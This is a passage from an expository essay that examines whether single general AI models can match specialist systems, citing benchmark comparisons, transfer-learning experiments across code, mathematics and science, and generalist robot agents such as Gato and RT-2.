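The choice can change the result. Suppose the developers of the slow learner in the example put it through the six lessons before release. If the measurement starts at release, the system begins with 500 of the 1,000 bits and needs no further lessons. Then $P = 0.5$, $E = 0$ and $GD = 0.5$, so its intelligence rises from 0.25 to 1, the same as the fast learner's. The inefficiency disappears from the score because priors count only what a system has kept, whereas experience also counts what it had to see again.

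A defender of language models can say that this is fair, since people get the same treatment. Babies seem to be born expecting objects to hold together and other creatures to have goals. Evolution took a very long time to produce this knowledge, and the formula does not count it against people. But Chollet argues that evolution can pass on very little information through genes, so people must inherit only sparse, basic knowledge. Pretraining seems to supply such basic knowledge, and it also supplies chemistry, law and French grammar, which people have to study.

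Chollet's terms favour judging the training process, because he calls the training algorithm the intelligent system and the finished network a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. This made sense for networks that each played one game. It fits less well if a finished model can learn a new task from its prompt, because the model then does some of the learning itself. It is legitimate to measure either how efficiently developers can produce a capable model or how efficiently that model can learn something new, but the second is more relevant to whether the model is general. Researchers can study it by giving finished models tasks that were not in their training data.

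### When only skill matters

Many users have no reason to care how a system acquired its skills. A hospital that wants accurate readings of scans doesn't need to know how many scans the system was trained on. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the only aim is to do the task as specified. Similarly, a wide range of skills matters for a model's effect on jobs, however the model acquired them. Kelly's forecast that no AI would be general purpose is also about range, so evidence of broad skill is enough to test it.

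Skill on known tasks is a poor guide to performance on work that keeps changing or that nobody has done before. The seed AI in Chollet's 2017 essay is the extreme case, because it would have to invent new AI designs, and no developer could give it examples of designs that do not exist yet.

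## Can one model match systems built for a single task?

In 2017 nobody could properly test Kelly's maxim that specialists beat a generalist at each job, because no system then did more than a few things. Researchers can now compare a single language model with specialized systems in several fields, and the specialized systems do not always win.

### The range of one current model

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved biologists and security teams. The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which compares the model with general models from OpenAI and Google.

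| Kind of work | Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Best score from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% |
| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.1 | 89.3% | 81.5% |
| Questions from many academic fields | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| Reading charts | Chartography | 73.4% | 72.5% |
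| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 51.4% | 53.9% |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 20.8% |

The table has no mathematics score, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that about 1,000 copies of Fable, working together for 30 hours, converted an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Another general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to The Next Web (2026).

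Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, also ranks Fable 5.2 first. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 on an index where the median model has 40. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the same firm, lists the nine tests in the index, which cover office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Fable was the most expensive of the 73 models whose costs the firm compared, at $26.54 per task.

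This is far more range than Kelly expected of any one machine mind. But the table compares the model only with other general models, so the scores do not test his maxim. Testing it requires comparisons with systems built for one job.

### A general model against a medical one

In 2023, one of the strongest medical language models was Google's Med-PaLM 2. Google had fine-tuned a general model (trained it further) on medical questions and used elaborate prompts with examples written by experts. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers asked whether the medical training was necessary. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 without medical fine-tuning and relied instead on a prompting method called Medprompt. For each exam question, a program finds similar practice questions and shows them to GPT-4, along with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier.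 GPT-4 then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 90.2% with this method on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google had reported 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. This result refutes the strict version of the trade-off claim. It is weaker evidence that specialising doesn't help, because the two systems started from different general models and GPT-4 may have been the better one. Medprompt also gave GPT-4 specialised help through practice questions, although GPT-4 kept all its other abilities. The exam questions cover only a small part of a doctor's work.

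### Hand-built strategies in programming contests

OpenAI compared some of its own models with each other. In 2024 it entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. For each part of each problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. A procedure that OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand then grouped the candidates and chose which to submit.

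*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model. OpenAI sampled only 1,000 programs per problem and chose among them by a much simpler method. Even so, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a second program that was slow but simple, and comparing the outputs of the two. This partly replaced the strategy that engineers had written for o1-ioi.

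The result shows that a better general model can make an older specialist obsolete, but specialising still helped teams in these contests that did not have the strongest general model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, returned to an engineered strategy. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to write many programs for each problem. Their software grouped the programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from each group in turn. With this strategy, the model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems, which no downloadable model had done before. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) goes further by retraining the models themselves on contest problems, rewarding programs that run correctly.

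### Proof systems at the mathematical olympiad

A general model has also matched specialized systems in mathematics. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 only for mathematics, and together they solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, worked in ordinary language and solved five of that year's six problems, a gold-medal score.

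The problems differed between the two years, and DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, so the gain does not measure the value of generality. A fairer comparison is with Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic to write computer-checked proofs. Aristotle also solved five of the 2025 problems. That tie counts against the strict trade-off claim, though Aristotle's proofs had the advantage that nobody needed to check them by hand.

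### Specialists made from general models

All these comparisons mix two things, how specialised a system is and how good a model its developers started from. A cleaner test would compare a general model with a specialised version of itself. OpenAI did something close to this when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. On a legal test in which any piece of work with an invented citation scores zero, the general model passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra for Law, a version that OpenAI configured for lawyers, did better still. These are OpenAI's own results, and the IBTimes UK report does not give the size of the difference between the two versions.

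Specialising should usually help in a test like this, since developers can leave out adjustments that make the model worse. The looser claim that specialists usually win is therefore safe if it means that specialised versions of a general model usually beat the original. But this is very different from Kelly's picture of many separate kinds of mind, each built for its own purpose. Astra for Law is a general model with some adjustments, and most of what it needs for legal work, such as reading, writing and following an argument, comes from the general model.

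### Proteins, chess and weather

The case for specialized systems is stronger when the task is far from reading and writing. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. DeepMind designed its network and training for this one task, and AlphaFold set a new standard of accuracy.

General models have begun to do well on neighbouring problems. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing viruses that deliver gene therapies. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so Mythos 5 could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this task, but it beat "protein language models", which are networks dedicated to protein tasks. However, Anthropic describes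 shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and it does not say whether anyone had adapted the protein models to this type of virus. A model trained on many measurements of the same shell would be harder to beat.

Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* also reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. This is closer to AlphaFold's task, but without AlphaFold's score on the same 34 shells, we can't tell whether the general model has caught up. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 outperformed "most AI systems built specifically to control robots" on a simulated two-armed robot. The word "most" suggests that at least one specialized system did as well or better.

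Chess engines outplay general-purpose language models mainly because they use a kind of computation that suits chess, and only indirectly because they do nothing else. A good engine examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2's output at about 103 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so the model could not write out a search of that size during a game. A language model trained only on chess would have the same handicap if it had to search in writing.

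Weather forecasting is similar. DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on about four decades of weather records and takes in the state of the whole atmosphere as numbers on a grid. A language model would have to process the same numbers as text, which is a very inefficient way to forecast weather.

### The argument from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that we should expect such cases. A system has a finite amount of energy to spend on learning. The more tasks it divides this energy among, the less each task gets, and with infinitely many tasks each share falls to zero. A system that spends all its energy on one task should therefore do that task better. They find the same pattern in biology, where an organism that can live in many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them, and in markets, where competition removes firms that do not perform well enough. They advise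 using separate AI systems for tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks require the same general abilities, which take 90 units of a network's capacity, and each task needs another 10 units of its own. A specialist then needs 100 units, so ten specialists need 1,000 in total. A generalist needs only 190 to do all ten tasks equally well. If no system may have more than 100 units, the specialists perform much better, because the generalist has only one unit left for each task after the shared part. But a company that can sell its generalist to ten groups of customers may be able to pay for 190. If the tasks have nothing in common and each needs 100 units of its own, the generalist needs 1,000 units and has no advantage.

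So the argument works for systems of equal size when capacity is scarce. It doesn't establish the trade-off claim, which is that the specialist wins even when developers spend far more on the general system. The history of medical models fits the example. *From Medprompt to o1* says that training on medical text was crucial when models were small, but that larger general models could later do without it. The comparison with biology is weaker for the same reason. A bird that eats both seeds and nectar has to compromise because its beak can have only one shape, whereas a developer can often make a network bigger.

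Larger models cost more, which gives the argument from markets some force here. A customer with one simple, repetitive job has little reason to pay for Fable 5.2. But the cheaper choice can also be a general model. thezvi reports that Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5, its small general model, for simple, high-volume work such as sorting documents.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point to proofs that planning becomes intractable in the worst case, when an agent must handle arbitrary environments. A specialised agent can avoid this by dealing only with environments whose structure it knows. But a general agent can also use a problem's structure once it has recognised the kind of problem, so it does not have to solve the hardest planning problem to plan a delivery route.

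They have a better reply to the results from programming contests. They accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. But in their view, although engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein system, the system will still gain from working only on proteins. By this reasoning, o3's victory is evidence against hand-written strategies, but not much evidence about specialization, since o3's training had taught it a great deal about programming. The virus-shell result is better evidence against their view, because Anthropic had not aimed the training at that task.

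One exception makes their position hard to test. They predict that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. If every successful generalist counts as a collection of specialists, no result could contradict the prediction.

### Are general models specialists inside?

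The exception refers to a design used in many large language models, in which some layers contain separate sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to one or a few of them. The others are not used for that token, so developers can give a model many more weights without much more computation per token. Goldfeder and colleagues call this an acknowledgment that uniform sharing has limits, and conclude that these models are only "seemingly" general.

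Developers of mixture-of-experts models do not usually assign subjects to the experts. The router and the experts learn together, and training determines how the experts divide the work. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Biology and philosophy papers went to much the same experts, and the choice seemed to depend more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found more specialisation in their own model, OLMoE, where some experts were especially active on scientific papers or on code. The amount of specialisation therefore varies with how developers build and train the model.

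Even if a model divided its work perfectly among specialised parts, that would not support the trade-off claim, which is about whole systems. A user sends every task to the same model and gets an answer from it, whatever happens inside. A hospital that can treat almost any illness is a general hospital, and it can do so because it employs specialists. The human brain also has specialised regions. If specialised parts made a whole system specialised, the claim that humans are specialised would be true of any mind with such parts, and would have no bearing on how many things people can learn to do.

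The design does support the weaker claim that the best general systems may have to divide their work. If experts improve a model because different inputs need different treatment, then using the same parameters for every input makes the model worse. Tasks can also interfere with each other during training, which researchers call negative transfer. Both problems affect how general systems should be built, but they give no reason to expect that these systems must perform worse than single-task systems.

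### When a general model uses a specialist program

A general model can also use specialized programs. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of protein-design programs and asked it to design proteins that attach to given targets. The model chose where on each target the protein should attach, selected and ran the programs, and recovered from failures. Anthropic says that the model matched or beat skilled people who used such tools, and that nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. Those candidates still need further testing.

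Whether this counts against the trade-off claim depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, the specialist programs still do their own part of the job better, and the claim holds for that part. If the system includes the programs, it can match any specialist program by running it. The claim is then false, but only trivially, because anyone could make the same "generalist" by putting every specialist program on one computer with a menu. The achievement in Anthropic's experiment was deciding what to run and what to do when a run failed, which a menu can't do. That is a separate task, and the model's performance on it should be compared with that of the people who normally do it.

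In another project that Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 built a specialised system itself, working for more than a week with only high-level human direction. It gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a new network to recognise cells that do the same job in different animals. According to Anthropic, this network outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*, although it was 100 times smaller. Anthropic had not yet published the full results, so outsiders could not check the comparison. If the comparison is correct, a specialist was still the best at the task, but it is harder to credit the specialist when a general model built it.

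Kelly's maxim does not cover this case, because a Swiss Army knife cannot make a better screwdriver. The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI fits it better. They call this goal "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. A model that could quickly build a good specialist for any useful task would come close to meeting that definition, and it would also be general in that it could learn many new things. Their disagreement with people who expect general AI is then largely about the word "general" and whether one model should do all the work itself.

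## Does training in one domain improve performance in another?

A language model could be good at law, chemistry and programming because learning one subject helped it with the others, or because its developers trained it enough on each subject separately. Test scores alone would not show which explanation is right.

In the earlier example of ten tasks, a generalist needed fewer resources than ten specialists only because the tasks shared most of what they required. Researchers can find out how much real tasks share by measuring transfer, the effect of training on one kind of task on performance at another. If transfer is large and positive, a generalist can beat a specialist in the specialist's own field when both had the same training in that field, which would be strong evidence against the trade-off claim. If transfer is close to zero, a broad model is more like a collection of separate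 skills, which fits the many-dimensions claim. If transfer is negative, learning a new skill makes the model worse at the old ones.

### How researchers measure transfer

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same network. One copy trains on domain A, the other does not, and both take a test in domain B. To judge whether the effect is large, it helps to compare it with direct training on B. Let $s_0$ be the score on B before training, $s_A$ the score after training on A, and $s_B$ the score after the same amount of training on B. The relative transfer is then

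$$\frac{s_A - s_0}{s_B - s_0}$$

Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test, 50% after training on programming, and 60% after training on mathematics instead. The relative transfer from programming to mathematics is the first gain divided by the second, which is 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that training on programming helped as much as training on mathematics, and a negative value would mean that it lowered the score.

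Adding code to a model's training text also gives it more data, which may itself improve its scores. If researchers keep the total fixed, adding code means removing text, and a worse score in history may only reflect less training on history. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) uses both designs to address these problems. With the total fixed, its half-code mixture had 66 billion tokens of code and 66 billion of text. With the amount of text fixed, the mixture had 132 billion of each, and the paper compares the resulting model with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text.

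Gains that look like transfer can also come from data quality, since code is usually tidier than web pages and a model might benefit from that. The training data may also overlap with the test, as when a web page about programming contains worked mathematics. Finally, a newly pretrained model often fails to give its answer in the format the scoring program requires. Training on almost any subject can fix this and so raise scores across subjects.

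### Early multitask models

Google's T5, from 2019, put translation, summarising and question answering into a single format, with text as both input and output. Training on all the tasks at once usually worked less well than pretraining on ordinary text and then fine-tuning on each task alone. In 2021, ExT5 mixed 107 tasks into pretraining and did better than T5 on several collections of tests. The same year, Google researchers fine-tuned a model called FLAN on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, and it improved on kinds of task they had left out of training. But the same method made models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer worse at the left-out tasks.

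### What programming does for other skills

Developers include code in pretraining even for models not intended for programming, because many believe it improves reasoning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained 64 models to test this in *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025). In one experiment, they trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%.

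The model trained on 25% code did best at reasoning in ordinary language, but it beat the text-only model by only 3.4% in relative terms, so a score of 50% would have become about 52%. Reasoning held up until code made up 75% of the data, and the model trained only on code did 18.3% worse than the text-only model. Scores for knowledge of the world fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%, while programming scores rose steadily from zero.

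The order of the data also mattered. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code and markup, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, but about 14% lower on world knowledge. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same trends in models with 2.8 billion parameters, which is still very small by current standards.

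Petty and colleagues trained five models, each with 374 million parameters, on each mixture of text and code. In one test, the models had to turn sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" might appear in training only as the object of a verb, and the model would then have to handle it as the subject. Harder cases put a familiar phrase structure in an unfamiliar position. On these cases, in a simplified version of the test, the trend line for accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code when the total amount of data was fixed, and by 16.5 points when the amount of text was fixed. Code also improved multi-digit arithmetic, although with a fixed total, performance peaked when code was 40–50% of the data.

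Models trained on more code got worse at other skills, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker was implying, and answering questions like how many legs a horse has. This happened even when code was added without reducing the amount of text, so training on less text cannot fully explain the decline. When the total amount of training data was fixed, adding code significantly increased the spread of effects across the multiple-choice tasks in a large and varied collection, and improved performance on the tasks that benefited most. The change in average performance was not statistically significant.

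### Why code might help

Petty and colleagues found that the formulas improved because the models had become better at working out who did what to whom. Programs use the same names in many different combinations, which may be good practice for this. Programmers also have to balance their brackets, so one might expect a model trained on code to write better-formed expressions, but the training hardly improved the brackets in the formulas.

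Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, suspect that much of the benefit of training on code comes from the explanations around it. They separated the "pure code" (standalone programs without comments) in a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens from material that alternates code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then removed only the pure code and replaced it with more of everything else.

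The model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics tests, on average, than the one trained without it. It scored 47.16% lower on olympiad problems but 0.4% higher on simple word problems. Zhao and colleagues point out that Aryabumi's team had counted web-page markup as code, and markup files contain a lot of ordinary prose. This could explain much of the conflict between the two studies. But the model without pure code was also trained on more mathematics, which was part of the material that replaced the code, so part of the 14.38% difference probably comes from direct training on mathematics.

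In another experiment, they kept the amount of mathematics fixed but used more passages that set out their reasoning in explicit steps. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, with almost no loss in programming. They found these passages with a classifier trained to recognise code, so a code-like layout seems useful even when the content is purely mathematical. This is good evidence that structure matters, but it also reflects better direct training, since the passages and the tests were both mathematical.

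Transfer from mathematics to programming was just as uneven. Including mathematics in training raised scores on one set of programming-contest problems by 37.11% but lowered scores on predicting what a program will do by 17.30%. Most people would call both tasks programming, so labels like "code" and "mathematics" are evidently too coarse to predict what will transfer.

Other controlled experiments support this. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026) trained small models on abstract data generated by algorithms before training them on language. The abstract data made up as little as 1% of pretraining, yet it raised scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require several facts in sequence. It did not consistently raise scores on questions that require combining or comparing independent facts. The benefit was much smaller when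 they mixed the abstract data with language, and it disappeared when they used the abstract data after pretraining.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. In models with 1 billion parameters, more code went with worse scores on two tests of physical common sense and somewhat better scores on social reasoning. Three mixtures are too few to establish a correlation with much confidence, but Zhao's team also found losses of a little over 2% on the same two physical tests.

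Even direct training does not always work at this scale. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) describes models whose pretraining differed only in a 30% slice of the data. Training on a task had a detectable effect on performance at that task for only 14 of 27 tasks. The task families the models learned best were not always the ones that helped most with code.

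### When training on mathematics carries over

Researchers can compare training methods with less compute after pretraining, because every run can start from the same pretrained model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions.

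Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that in most of them the gains had not carried over to other fields. They then trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and another by imitating solutions from a larger model. The table gives average scores on four tests of each type.

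| Type of test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little or no reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Most of the apparent transfer comes from a planning test, on which reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain in other reasoning by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives about 80% for reinforcement learning. Without the planning test, the figure would be only about 15%. The imitating copy reached 68.6 on the same test, so both copies may have just learned to give answers in the required form. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine,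 reinforcement learning added 15.1, 10.9 and 2.6 points. These gains are real but much smaller than the average gain of 26 points in mathematics.

Huan's team attribute the difference between the two methods to how much each one changes the model. Reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word probabilities less than the other method did, and mainly affected words such as "But" and "So" that connect steps of an argument. The team also measured changes in the network's internal activity. On the tests that need little reasoning, these changes were nearly the same for both copies in the table (36.9 and 38.2), yet one copy improved and the other lost more than half its score. The amount of internal change therefore cannot fully explain the difference in results.

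The result also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Unlike Qwen, Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Some of Qwen's apparent transfer could therefore come from learning to follow instructions, which Gemma could already do.

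Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategy a model chooses. Let $\pi_0$ be the model's original probabilities for different strategies on some new problem. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the strategies that would solve it, and $\mathcal{S}$ the strategies that training favoured most on similar problems. In their simplified model, after long training, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

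$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}$$

Suppose a model derives a formula 40% of the time, checks every case 20% of the time, works backwards 10% of the time and guesses the rest. After training on mathematics, it only derives formulas and works backwards, in the same proportion as before, so it does the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. If a new problem can be solved either with a formula or by checking every case, the chance that the model picks a suitable strategy rises from 60% to 80%. If only checking every case works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and hurt another, without the model learning or forgetting how to carry out any strategy.

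Their examination of the Qwen model's solutions partly supports this. Over 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies might be new, or the original model might use them so rarely that they didn't appear in 16 attempts.

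When a stronger model does the teaching, some of what looks like transfer between subjects may be mathematical ability the student learned from the teacher. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model answered questions about code or science while a teacher model guided its answers, and the student generally improved at mathematics. Changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject.

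### Negative transfer

Training on one subject can erase earlier skills or make later ones harder to learn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *When Domains Interact*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and a mixed set of puzzles. After training on science alone, the model scored 38.3% on a hard science test. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, about what random guessing would give on a four-option test. When the model trained on mathematics first and then science, it scored 40.8%. Science training also made logic harder to learn, with accuracy reaching 80.5% when science came first and 88.1% without it.

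Mixing the subjects during training avoided most of this damage. The model scored 63.8% in logic after training on science, mathematics and logic in that order, 87.3% after training on them in the reverse order, and 95.4% after training on all three together.

Training on harder problems in one subject can also hurt performance in another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either a broad set of mathematics problems or mainly the difficult ones. The difficult set raised the score on a mathematics competition test from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the model trained on it scored 73.1% on a simple programming test, compared with 82.3% for the model trained on the broad set.

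Training on many human languages involves a similar trade-off. In 2020, Facebook researchers working on a multilingual model called XLM-R found that adding languages at first helped those with little training text, which benefited from related languages. Beyond about 15 languages, a network of fixed size got worse overall. Going from 7 languages to 100 reduced average accuracy on a test of sentence understanding from 71.8% to 67.7%, and making the network larger recovered some of the loss. This fits the earlier point that generalists lose the most when capacity is scarce. But in Aryabumi's experiments, the trade-off between programming and ordinary language was greater in the larger models.

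### How transfer compares with direct training

Yang's team trained a separate model on each of four subjects and tested every model on all four, so we can calculate the relative transfer for each subject. For each one, the table compares the gain from training on that subject with the average gain from training on the other three.

| Subject of the test | Gain from its own data | Average gain from other subjects | Relative transfer |
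|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 points | 21.1 points | 0.82 |
| Science | 27.3 points | 13.6 points | 0.50 |
| Puzzles | 26.7 points | 3.2 points | 0.12 |
| Logic | 76.6 points | 8.5 points | 0.11 |

The two high values are probably inflated. On the science test, the model started at about 10%, below the 25% that guessing would give, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics or logic raised its score only to about 20%, which is still below chance and doesn't show that it learned any science. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, so a similar rise after training on logic might not come from anything the model learned about logic.

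Their own experiments cover six domains, with 3,000 examples of each, and show the same division. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other domains, especially on the easier tests. Logic, predicting the behaviour of programs, and answering questions about tables improved substantially only after training on data from the same domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three domains well, so almost any further training could bring out abilities the model already had. This is plausible, but they did not vary the pretraining to test it.

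A model trained on all six domains together generally matched or beat the models trained on a single domain. Each specialist was trained on the same 3,000 examples from its domain as the generalist, which was also trained on 15,000 examples from the other five. This is evidence against the trade-off claim, though a specialist trained on 18,000 examples from its own domain, the generalist's total, might have beaten the generalist there.

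Training a model in one subject does improve its performance in others, but usually much less than direct training would. For logic and puzzles, the transferred gain was about a tenth as large as the gain from direct training, and training on code improved reasoning in ordinary language by a few per cent. A developer who wants a model to be good at a new kind of problem usually has to train it on that kind of problem, and much of the breadth of current models probably comes from developers having done this many times.

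However, these experiments measure only what training on one subject adds to a model that has already been pretrained on many. Yang's model went from 21% to 98% on the logic test after training on 5,000 problems. An untrained network could not have learned from those problems in the same way, because it could not have read them. Pretraining had supplied the vocabulary, the grammar and some ability to follow an argument, which every subject in the table needs. The skills are therefore not wholly separate, even though most still need their own training.

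## Does the generality extend to agents that see, act and handle objects?

Most of the skills compared so far involve reading and writing. Kelly's forecast that no single machine would do everything better than people also covers physical work, such as cooking, driving and repairing things. Researchers call a single trained model a "generalist agent" if it acts in several settings, such as games, computer screens and robot bodies.

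### How one network can read, see and act

The tokens that a language model predicts can stand for things other than words. In 2022, DeepMind used this to build Gato, a network that could use the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato's software first turns everything into one kind of sequence. Text becomes tokens numbered from 0 to 31,999. An image becomes a row of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, and each square fills one place in the sequence. A motor command, such as the force to apply at a joint, is a number between −1 and 1. The software divides this range into 1,024 equal bins and gives each bin a token number from 32,000 to 33,023, so a command of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

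During training, Gato learned to predict the actions in recorded sequences of observations and actions. When it controls a robot, it predicts the tokens for the next action, software converts them into motor commands, and the robot moves. The next camera image is then added to the sequence. Gato produces words in a conversation and motor commands on a robot because the earlier part of the sequence indicates which kind of token should follow.

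DeepMind trained Gato, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters (less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3), on 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored at least halfway between random actions and an expert. The experts were mostly AI programs, each trained for a single task, and Gato had learned by imitating them. Halfway is a low standard, and a system that reaches it on hundreds of tasks fits Kelly's comparison to a Swiss Army knife quite well.

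DeepMind also trained a network of the same size as Gato on Atari games alone. It beat the average human score in 44 games, while Gato did so in 23. This fits the argument from finite resources, which predicts that a specialist will outperform a generalist of the same capacity.

There is little evidence that learning some tasks helped Gato with others. DeepMind left four tasks out of the training, then fine-tuned the network on each. According to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Gato outperformed models trained specifically for the task in every case except a boxing video game. DeepLearning.AI finds this hint of transfer more interesting than one giant network's ability to do what 600 small ones could, but four tasks are too few to show much.

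### Transfer from the web and from other robots

Google built its next systems on models already trained on web data. PaLM-E, from March 2023, fed camera images and sensor readings into a language model, which wrote a plan in words for separate controllers to carry out. It performed much better when trained on data from several robots together with web images than when trained on one robot's data alone. But writing a plan is close to what language models already do, so this was easier than controlling the robot's movements directly.

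RT-2, from July 2023, produced the motor commands itself, as strings of whole numbers. It succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which had learned from the same robot data. RT-1 was also a far smaller network, so the difference may reflect size as well as RT-2's training on web data. In Google's other comparison, which held size constant, a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 succeeded in 42% of trials when it started from web pretraining and 9% when it learned from robot data alone.

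This is a large effect, but the transferred knowledge was about what things are. RT-2 could move a drink can to a photograph of a named singer because it had learned to recognise the singer from web data and to move cans from robot data. Google reported that RT-2 learned no new motions from the web data.

A robot may be able to learn new motions from other robots' data. Later in 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. Its researchers retrained RT-2 on much of this pool and tested it on skills that appeared only in another robot's data. Retraining raised the success rate from 27.3% to 75.8%. The rate was 42.8% when they left out the other robot's data, so that data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

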